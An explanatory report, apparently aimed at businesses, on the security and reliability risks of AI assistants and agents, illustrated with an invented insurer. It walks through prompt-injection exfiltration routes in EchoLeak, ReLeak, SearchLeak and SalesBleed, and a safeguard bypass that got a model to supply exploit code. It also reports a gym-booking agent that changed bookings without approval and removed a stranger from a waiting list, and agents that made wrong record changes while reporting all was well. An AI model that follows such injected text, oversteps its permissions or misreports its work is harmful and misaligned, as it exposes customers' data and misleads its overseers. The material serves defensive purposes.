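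The main drawback of scanning is false alarms, especially when attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails would raise about ten false alarms a day and catch an attack every eleven days, or roughly 110 false alarms for each real one. These figures are invented, but any filter for a rare event has this problem. After a few weeks the staff would probably release flagged messages without reading them closely. The vendor could make the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. Emails like EchoLeak's would be particularly hard to catch, because a filter that flagged instructions addressed to the recipient would hold up much of the insurer's ordinary mail.

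### Blocking the way out

A vendor can also assume that some injections will succeed and try to stop data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and its web page loaded images only from approved addresses. The EchoLeak attack got past both defenses. The link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and the approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, included a Teams service that fetched outside pages on request. The browser contacted only that service, which then contacted the attacker's address.

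Bing was already on that approved list in 2025, and it forwarded the data in ReLeak. SearchLeak, an earlier flaw in the enterprise Copilot that required a click, used a similar Bing route. Any large company's list of trusted addresses probably includes at least one service that forwards requests, and the vendor has to find every such service.

SalesBleed got data past Salesforce's list of trusted addresses by sending it in domain name system (DNS) lookups. DNS is the internet's address book, which a computer uses to find a website before contacting it. The lookup contains the site's name, and whoever owns that name can see the lookup.

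Asking the user to confirm each outbound link helps only if the assistant can ask before the link is followed. In ReLeak's file route, Microsoft's servers followed the link after the employee had finished. The user may also be unable to tell whether a link is safe. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) notes that the SearchLeak link was on a Microsoft domain, so even filters for suspicious links might have let it pass.

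Blocking the ways data can leave an AI assistant limits some products more than others. The insurer would lose little if its drafts had no images or links, since a handler can paste in the address of a repair shop. Copilot would lose much more, because customers pay for an assistant that searches the web, creates files and runs code. Faisal observes that each of these abilities became a new way for data to leave. A buyer can at least ask the vendor to switch off the ones it doesn't need.

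Vendors usually combine several of these defenses, but the combination can look stronger than it is because attackers can adapt to it. A classifier, a trained model and a link filter that each stopped nine attacks in ten would together let through only one in a thousand, but only if their failures were independent and the attacker didn't adjust the attack to get past them. Ravia's team worked through Copilot's barriers one at a time until it had an email that passed all of them, and that email would have worked repeatedly until Microsoft changed something. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. This is good advice for a custom-built system, but when anyone can subscribe to a product, an attacker can practice on a private account and leave no trace in the victim's records.

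### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Because models can still be confused, David C puts more trust in ordinary code that limits what the system can do, regardless of the model's output. He points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and to a later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on architectures for different situations. The general idea is to keep text from strangers away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

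In the insurer's case, one component would decide, without seeing the email, to find the sender's record, extract the facts of the claim and write a draft. A second model would read the email but have no tools, and could return only a few items in fixed forms, such as a date, a policy number and a type of damage. Program code would check these items and run the steps. The white text could still affect what the second model returns, but it could not add a search for another customer's file.

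A hidden instruction could still reach another customer's record indirectly, by making the second model return that customer's policy number. The code therefore has to check that the number belongs to the sender. The draft is also a weak point if the model that writes it sees both the full email and the customer record. Outside text and private data are then together again, and only the limits on what the system can send out protect the insurer.

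If that model sees only the extracted items, the design is much safer but the letters are worse. A customer who mentions that her husband died in the accident would get a correct reply about the bumper, with no mention of his death. If another customer writes that the recommended garage has closed and asks for a different one, he would get no answer, because nobody planned a step for that question. The insurer would have to send such emails to a person, and whether the assistant is still worth its price would depend on how many there are.

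David C also describes a simpler rule, from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. The assistant could then open a sender's own record while reading the sender's email, and nothing else. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, since an outsider has no right to read a company's internal files. But the insurer could no longer use the assistant to compare a new claim with other people's claims, which might reveal that two customers had reported damage to the same car. The insurer would have to run that check in a separate program that never reads the email's free text.

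Many vendors will tell buyers that their products solve the problem. Ravia's article ends by recommending his own company's guardrails, which he says protect any such assistant against this type of attack. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how theirs reduces it. The insurer could ask its vendor what would happen if the white text got past every filter. A good answer would name the records the assistant could still open and the places it could still send them.

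## Data leaks and agents with too much access

The white text in the claims email works only if a stranger plants it and the model obeys it. A company can also lose data, or control of its systems, when nobody has tricked the model and the software is working as designed. This happens in four main ways:

1. Staff paste confidential material into AI tools that their employer has not approved.
2. A vendor keeps what its customers send, or trains a model on it.
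3. An assistant finds files that old permissions left open to everyone.
4. An agent runs on credentials that reach much further than its task requires.

### Copies outside the company

In the simplest form of shadow AI, a claims handler who has to get through a ten-page medical report might paste it into a free chatbot on a private account. The handler means no harm and gets a decent summary, but the report has gone to a company with which the insurer has no contract, and the insurer has no record that it left.

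The harm from pasting company data into a public chatbot depends on what the data is. If a programmer pastes an access key along with some code and reports the mistake, the company can cancel the key within minutes. If a claims handler pastes a customer's medical history, the insurer has no equivalent fix. The insurer can block well-known chatbots on its own computers, but a handler can still photograph the page with a phone and upload it to a chatbot. An approved tool that does the job equally well would probably prevent more of these leaks than a ban.

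Approved tools create copies too. The insurer's assistant sends each email and customer record to the application vendor, which passes them to the laboratory. Either company may store the text to show users their history, trace faults or look for misuse, a practice called retention. While the text is stored, a thief can steal it, the vendor's staff may be able to read it and a court can demand it. The vendor can delete it on a schedule.

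Training on customers' text is harder to reverse than storing it. During training, a laboratory uses the text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model can memorize passages, especially ones that occur many times, and reproduce them for somebody else, even though it doesn't keep the documents as files. A vendor can delete a stored email on request, but to be certain of removing the email's influence from a trained model, it would have to train the model again without that email.

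A buyer should therefore ask about retention and training separately, since a vendor that never trains on customer data may still store it for months. The buyer should also ask about every other use of its data beyond answering the request, because one customer's data can reach another without any training. Suppose the software company picks twenty good claims letters from its customers and puts them into the system prompt as examples for every insurer it serves. Text from one insurer's letters could then appear in another's drafts.

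The answers can differ between products from the same company, because consumer and business versions may have different default settings. If an insurer has negotiated strict terms for its assistant, those terms don't protect it when a handler uses a private account with the same lab.

### Files that were open all along

Suppose the insurer connects its shared drive to the assistant. Years ago, someone in human resources saved a list of planned job cuts in a folder that the whole company could open, but no one else knew it was there. A handler then asks the assistant whether any changes are coming in the motor claims team, and it summarizes the list.

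The assistant has followed the permissions exactly, since the handler was always allowed to open that file. But the handler used to have to know the folder or guess the file's name to find it, whereas the assistant searches by content.

The vendor can't fix this, because it can't know which files the insurer meant to keep private. The insurer has to find the folders that are open to everyone and restrict access to those that shouldn't be. In a large company that could take months, so it is safer to connect a few checked folders and add others later than to connect the whole drive and list exceptions. As a simple test before launch, the insurer can log in as a junior employee and ask the assistant about salaries, dismissals and passwords. It should repeat the test from time to time, because staff keep creating new folders and sharing links.

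### Agents on borrowed credentials

An assistant that searches with the user's own permissions at least can't exceed them, but many agents use someone else's permissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes data that the security company Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Employees build agents inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools, and those agents often run with the permissions of whoever built them.

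A tool usually gets this access through an OAuth grant, which an employee creates by clicking "allow" when the tool requests permission to read mail or files. The tool receives a token that lets it connect without the employee's password. The grant lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The data moves directly between cloud services, so it doesn't pass through filters on the company's own network.

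Suppose a claims manager builds an agent that chases repair garages for invoices and connects it through the manager's own account. The manager can read fraud investigations and staff appraisals, so the agent can too. When the agent opens a file, the log shows the manager's name. If the manager later moves to marketing, the agent may keep its old access.

Among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median company had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own permission settings to check. Nudge Security sells software for finding such tools, so its customers may not be typical. But it counted agents and connections directly, which is better evidence than asking managers for estimates. The median is far below the hundreds of agents that most German companies reported to ServiceNow, perhaps because Nudge Security's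 customers are smaller or its definition of an agent is narrower.

Attackers can also steal the access tokens that a connected supplier holds. Markovic recalls that in 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. JPMorgan's security chief had described this danger that spring, using a calendar tool as the example. Because customers couldn't protect Drift's copy of the tokens, they could only limit what each token gave access to and revoke it once they learned of the theft.

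### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners, gives detailed official advice on such agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency among them, announced it on May 1. The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented case:

| Class | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
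|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure, for instance because software checks permissions only at startup | An attacker moves from a support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behavior | An agent reaches its goal in an unintended way, or carries out a harmful request | An agent installs a security patch and deletes the firewall logs because a user asked for both |
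| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until the system strains, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct what caused an action | Several agents each make part of a wrong decision about a payment |

In the procurement case, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust whatever the procurement agent produces. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments through it. No alarm goes off because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

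The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a term that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre applies to language models. The procurement agent can become one even without a hidden instruction in an invoice. The firewall case has the same flaw, because the agent had permission to delete logs but the person asking did not, and the software checked only the agent's permissions.

The agencies also write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies already go beyond that, and the agencies acknowledge in the document's introduction that agents support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defense. In Nudge Security's data, 74% of companies had connected at least one Anthropic product to their other systems and 67% had connected an OpenAI product, most often to Google Workspace, where companies keep mail and files. The insurer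 would break the rule from the first day, because claims emails describe injuries and include home addresses and bank details.

The agencies don't seem to expect full compliance either. They include controls for "high-impact" actions, which a company that followed the rule would rarely need, and they end by advising companies to start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually. They don't sell agents, but people blame them for breaches and not for slow claims handling, so they have little reason to count what companies lose by waiting. The rule makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit.

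A company can't judge the risk from the task alone. In the agencies' procurement case, the attacker got in through a tool the company considered low-risk.

### The gym class

An AI agent can cause harm even on a low-stakes task such as booking a gym class. On August 10, 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a shortcut its user did not intend.

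The evidence is thin, since the agency relays the news report and doesn't mention an investigation of its own. It doesn't name the assistant or the gym, or explain how the agent was able to change a stranger's booking. Perhaps the gym's website hid that function from customers but its server accepted the command from anyone who sent it, in which case a person with some programming skill could have done the same. This explanation would fit the agency's advice that companies with online services scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

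The agency also advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The gym customer arguably did that. A better test, which David C proposes for prompt injection, is to work out the worst that someone could do with the agent's access. Drafting routine replies is low-risk for the insurer's assistant if its account can only read the sender's record, but not if the account can change any customer's bank details.

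The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had nothing to do with the agent. The insurer could end up in the gym's position if policyholders send their own agents to its claims website. The website must reject any command that the policyholder has no right to give, however well the insurer controls its own assistant.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves began taking about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance published an initial report five days later. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, give these steps:

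1. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team.
2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that did not exist. The last task was a coding test that contained malware.
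3. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On October 29, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they went on to take bitcoin and other currencies.

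These accounts don't explain what the AI tool was for, what it could access or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have asked it where to find passwords, had it run commands on colleagues' computers or taken over its credentials. A buyer would need a different defense against each of these attacks.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements as tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he says. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but playing down the attack's novelty does little to sell a new product. He is right about the methods, which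 have worked against companies for years.

AI may still have mattered at more than one step of the attack. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that co-chief executive Yi He said on November 28 that the exchange had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push and would tighten them again. According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which relays Yahoo Finance, she said the theft might be connected with overly broad access that Binance granted when it introduced internal AI tools. The final technical cause had not yet been established. If she is right, loosening access for AI tools also helped the attackers at steps where they used no AI. Her admission is fairly believable because it embarrasses the company, though neither outlet says which permissions were involved.

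Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. The company also tested employees with a simulated attack, which seven failed. InternetUA adds that Binance warned the seven they could lose their jobs if they failed again.

That threat may make staff more careful, but it could also make them slower to report a mistake. Segal points out that an engineer who ran a fake employer's code on a work laptop can't report it without admitting to a job search. He advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish people for such reports. The insurer could make the same promise to handlers who paste customer data into a chatbot, since it would otherwise hear about few of these cases.

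### An identity and a short-lived pass

The insurer can limit the damage from its own assistant with controls that take effect in sequence as a claims email comes in. Before the assistant opens anything, it needs its own account, separate from any handler's or administrator's, so that anyone reading the log can tell whether a person or the assistant opened a record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and they want systems to refuse any unregistered agent. The vendor has to build the assistant to support a separate account, and the insurer's IT department has to create the account and choose its rights.

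This fails when a vendor's installer uses an administrator's login to make setup easier and nobody changes it afterwards. It also fails for the agent the claims manager built to chase garages, because the IT department doesn't know it exists. Administrators can often require their approval before an employee connects a new tool, but if approval takes weeks, staff will probably go back to pasting data.

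The account should use temporary credentials instead of a permanent password. When an email arrives, the insurer's login system can issue a credential that covers only that job and expires after a few minutes, so a stolen copy soon stops working. Drift's stolen tokens would have been much less useful if they had been short-lived.

But some component has to request each new credential, and an attacker who controls that component can request credentials too. The Binance attackers controlled developers' computers for nine days before the theft. Short-lived credentials might have slowed the attackers down, but they could have waited for a developer to log in and then obtained new ones.

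### A check at every action

The customer database should check permission each time the assistant requests a record. Ordinary code runs the check, so nothing written in the email can override it. The agencies recommend a central service that checks identity and permission for every request. In their support-ticket case, the software checked only once, at startup, and kept relying on the result after an attacker had taken over a connected component.

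The check also has to cover the right facts. Checking only whether the claims assistant may read customer records is too broad, because the answer is always yes. The database should check whether the assistant may open this customer's record while working on this email. The vendor must pass the sender's verified identity along with each request, and the insurer must write the rule. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, by the Korean lawyer 이 (2026), makes the general point that a valid login doesn't prove that the task is legitimate.

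The same lawyer recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. The insurer's assistant needs only to view and draft. If the agent in the firewall case had been able to install patches but not delete logs, the insider's request would have failed.

Read-only access prevents unwanted changes but not leaks, as with the calendar tool in JPMorgan's example. Some systems offer only coarse choices, such as access to every mailbox or none. The insurer can avoid this problem by forwarding claims emails to a separate mailbox and connecting the assistant only to that mailbox.

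### Approval by habit

A person should approve any irreversible action before an agent takes it. The agencies' examples include deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network. They insist that the designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided for itself could skip the step. The vendor builds the approval screen, and the insurer chooses which actions require it.

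Approval often fails because people stop reading carefully. As an invented example, suppose a handler reviews 150 drafts a day and one in 300 contains a serious mistake, so a bad draft appears about every second day. Comparing each draft with the policy and the customer record would take perhaps three minutes, or seven and a half hours a day, leaving no time for other work. At twenty seconds each, the reviews take 50 minutes, but the handler is mostly checking that the letter sounds right. Many companies will face the same choice, since they bought the assistant to save the time that careful review takes.

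The insurer could instead let handlers skim routine acknowledgments and check closely only the replies that mention money, include another person's details or go to a new address. For those replies, the screen should show the actual recipient and the records the assistant opened, because a handler who sees only the assistant's summary can't check it against what the assistant did. The insurer can also plant a few faulty drafts each month and count how many the handlers catch, much as Binance tested its staff with a simulated attack.

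Approval is also worthless if an attacker controls the handler's computer, because the attacker can click the button. For the few actions that could ruin the company, a second person should approve on a different device. That is too slow for claims letters but would be reasonable for a large payout.

### Records and the off switch

When something goes wrong, the insurer needs to know which email set off the action, which records the assistant opened, what it wrote and who approved it. The vendor has to produce a log of all this, and the insurer should store it where the assistant can't change or delete it. The agencies recommend that a person review any request to delete logs. They also warn that agents produce so much repetitive text that investigators have trouble finding what matters.

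The log is another copy of the customers' data, so the lawyer 이 advises companies to limit what they record, how long they keep it and who may read it. Short retention protects customers if someone steals the log, but it hampers investigations. The Binance attack lasted about five months from the first download to the theft, so a company that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have lost its records of how the attack began. The insurer could delete the full text of emails from the log after a month and keep a list of actions and record numbers for a year or more.

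Data retention at the suppliers has to be set separately. The insurer's administrator can usually change only the settings the application vendor offers, and the vendor has to arrange retention with the laboratory. If the laboratory keeps nothing, it can't help reconstruct an incident later, so the insurer's own log matters more. The administrator should also recheck the settings when the vendor adds a feature, because a new voice or file function may store data somewhere else.

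Finally, the insurer needs a way to stop the assistant immediately. Someone has to disable its account, revoke its tokens and cancel its queued jobs, because tokens can still work and jobs can still run after the program is closed. Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking authorizations during the attack, which slowed its response. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and the last unauthorized one went through almost four hours after the first.

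An off switch can't reverse what an agent has already done, as the gym's customer found. People also have to take over the agent's work once it is off. If nobody at the insurer can still handle a claim without the assistant, the person on duty will hesitate to use the switch. The insurer should therefore test the switch on a quiet afternoon, with handlers writing the replies themselves, and check whether the assistant's old access tokens still work.

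## Wrong answers, model changes and lost service

Most problems with the insurer's assistant will probably not involve an attacker. The assistant may misread a policy, handle two identical claims differently or get worse when the laboratory replaces the model behind it. It may also stop working for an afternoon or for weeks. Companies rarely publish how often these failures happen, so the evidence comes mostly from people who build agents and from researchers who give agents the same task many times.

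### What builders report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot.

When respondents ranked five groups of challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance. Only 29 people with a deployed system answered this question, so the 38% is eleven people and the 3% is one. The top category includes speed, scale and computing resources as well as reliability. Protection against manipulation was in a different category, with testing and links to older software, so the ranking doesn't show whether builders worry less about attackers than about errors. In the interviews, though, teams said they currently put correct output ahead of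 security.

Builders cope mainly by giving their agents little freedom. In the survey, 68% of systems run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It decides only how to do each part.

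People also do most of the checking. Human review is part of the evaluation for 74% of systems, and 52% use a second model as a judge. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams (75%) have no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They rely on user feedback and compare versions in live use. Benchmarks are expensive to build in such fields, and mistakes can take a long time to show up. Teams whose AI agents handle insurance work may learn of a mistake only from a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval.

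The sample is limited because the researchers started with their own professional contacts and recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams work in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, so 60 people answered the one about steps and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. The main results also leave out agents that never reached a pilot, so they can't show that short workflows are why the other agents reached one. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists two of the models interviewees used, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, as retired by August 2026.

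### How small errors add up

Errors accumulate across steps, so shorter workflows tend to be more reliable. Suppose the insurer's assistant needs ten steps to handle a claim and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one claim in five contains a mistake. With 35 steps, the chance of a faultless claim falls below half.

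The steps in a real task aren't independent. If all the mistakes fall on the same few claims, perhaps those with illegible attachments, the assistant gets 2% of claims wrong and the other 98% right. If no claim contains more than one mistake, the 2% error rates of the ten steps add up to 20%, and only 80% of claims come out right. So 98% accuracy at each step can mean anything from 80% to 98% for the whole task, even before the assistant corrects any of its own errors.

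Agents correct some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76% of later errors of the same type. Agents that recovered completely finished more tasks, but partial recovery was hardly better than no recovery.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble this pattern, though it notes that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective.

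*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple probability model to show how much an agent's reliability depends on recovering from errors. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the figure rises to about six in ten. The probabilities are invented, but the result suggests that recovering from errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

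In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from an error. The annotation was also done by a language model. At the insurer, the assistant might open the file of the wrong Maria Schmidt at the second step, later read a license plate that doesn't match, and still draft a fluent letter about the wrong car.

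### What averages hide

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having each model try 507 invented business tasks 20 times each, including 100 tasks in auto insurance. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records. A program then checks the database, so the agent gets no credit for announcing a change it never made. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) similarly gave models eight attempts at each of 45 tasks that junior auditors normally handle.

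| Test | Model | Average success in one attempt | Tasks passed on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 attempts (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts (Li and colleagues) | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Business tasks, 20 attempts (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Audit tasks, 8 attempts (Huang and colleagues) | Best of eleven models | 69.2% | 44.4% |

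The gap between the two columns is less of a problem for Claude Opus 5 than it looks, because the model's failures are concentrated in about half of the tasks, which a buyer could leave to people. It passed all 20 attempts on almost half of the tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have done so on about three in 10,000. Kimi-K3's average is only nine points lower, but it passed every attempt on far fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a vendor could make it look excellent by demonstrating only its best attempts.

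Success in one line of business didn't reliably predict success in another. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at auto insurance, which was the hardest of the five areas on average. These figures don't apply directly to the insurer's assistant, which only drafts letters and which its vendor has presumably tuned for claims. The insurer should still worry that in about a tenth of the failed attempts, the agent made a change to a record that went through but was wrong, sometimes while reporting that all was well.

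*Bank-World* (2026) reported similar results on banking tasks. In one setting, an Opus model passed six of 25 tasks on all eight attempts and failed eight other tasks every time. A Gemini model passed 19 of the 25 at least once, but none on every attempt.

Newer models have improved less in this respect than in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, with low consistency between runs throughout. They turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it, but answers still varied, partly because of rounding differences inside busy servers. A vendor therefore can't remove the variation with one setting. Many models also did worse when the same instruction was worded differently, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". One of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks,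 and stronger models have appeared since, so the trend may have changed.

How much consistency the insurer needs depends on who reads the drafts. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The vendor could also run each difficult claim several times and pass it to a person when the results disagree. That might work, because inconsistency predicted failure in earlier research cited in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). But repeated runs multiply the cost of processing each of these claims and miss any mistake that the assistant makes every time.

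### When the laboratory changes the model

Upgrading to a better model can make a working product worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on all three benchmarks, but performance got reliably worse on between 5% and 8.3% of the questions. On each of those questions, the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. For an insurer, the affected questions might all concern hired cars. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still made many mistakes, so the share would probably be lower for easy work.

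Some of the damage affects only the format of the answers. On the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking program ignored minor layout differences. A claims handler wouldn't notice a missing line break, but the vendor's software may depend on the layout. If it expects the policy number alone on the first line and the new model puts a friendly sentence above it, the software may fail on every claim.

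The vendor can postpone such surprises by pinning a version, which means requesting a particular dated model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. If the vendor doesn't pin, the provider may update a hosted model without changing its address, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that release notes rarely document what changed in the model's behavior. Pan and colleagues also describe some teams that keep an old model running for work that a new one would break.

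Both methods work only until the provider retires the old model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, after which requests to that model will fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

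The insurer may never receive such a notice. Anthropic emails the customers who use the model through its own service, and here that customer is the application vendor. Some cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates. The vendor may also pass the work of replacing a model on to its customers. When Anthropic was about to retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the automation company Make told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* to replace the models in their own workflows, which would otherwise fail.

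Many developers act late even when they have been warned. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the public code site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown. The share of products that broke may be lower than 82%, because human coders classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs of a running system, and many of the projects may have had no users at the time. A commercial vendor with paying customers should do better, although popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

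Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time. After Anthropic's notices of roughly two to four months, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's warning for its Assistants API. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the Assistants API required rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. But Kim's other cases show the same tendency. A provider would also lose little by giving more time, since only about 8% of the projects moved to a competitor.

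Late changes are most dangerous when they cause no visible error. Kim found silent failures in about 8% of the genuine changes. In one program that identified dog breeds, the code caught the error from the missing model and returned "Golden Retriever" for every picture. The insurer's assistant could fail in a similar way by sending every claimant the same polite acknowledgment.

Regression tests can catch many of these problems before customers do. Before switching models, the vendor runs both the old and new ones on a set of past claims with known correct results. The set should include rare and expensive cases, and each case needs several runs. If the new model fails on a certain claim one time in four, a single run will miss the problem 75% of the time, but ten runs will miss it only about 6% of the time. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes sorting the tests by type of risk and blocking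 an update when results fall below a set limit. A vendor could then accept an update that makes the wording of letters slightly stiffer but block one that gets more deductibles wrong.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends continuous monitoring, since an unannounced change won't trigger a test before release. Monitoring can be inexpensive. *GardenBench* (2026), a general test that its developers run every day to catch drift, costs less than $50 a run. The vendor should keep its test cases in a form it can move to another tool, because testing tools can be discontinued too. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026.

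### When the service stops

The insurer's assistant works only when the vendor's software, the laboratory's model, a cloud company's servers and the insurer's own database are all available. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the assistant is available about 98% of the time and down for about 14 hours a month. A vendor's uptime promise may cover only its own software.

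An interruption can also leave a job half done. Suppose the assistant could send routine letters itself, and the connection drops just after it has sent one. Having received no confirmation, it sends the letter again. This mistake would only be embarrassing with a letter, but it would be expensive with a payout. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which, in 56% to 74% of cases, leading models repeated an action that was already under way. Attaching a unique number to every action, so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat, cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

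On June 12, 2026, a US export control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. They returned on July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its most advanced models.

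Few companies can have depended heavily on Fable 5, which had been on the market for only a few days, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that had been in daily use for a year would do far more damage. Pinning and a 60-day notice would not help, because both depend on the provider being free to keep its promise. The buyer may also be unable to foresee such an order. The insurer had no part in the dispute between Anthropic, Amazon's researchers and the government, and its letters about minor car damage posed no risk to anyone.

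The government let some US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on June 30. A European insurer, for example, would have had to wait until that date. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

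### Answers from another model

Even when Fable 5 is available, a different model may answer a request. From its launch, classifiers screened each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own applications, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Companies that had built their own software on Fable 5 received a refusal instead, and could choose to have their software retry the request on Opus 4.8.

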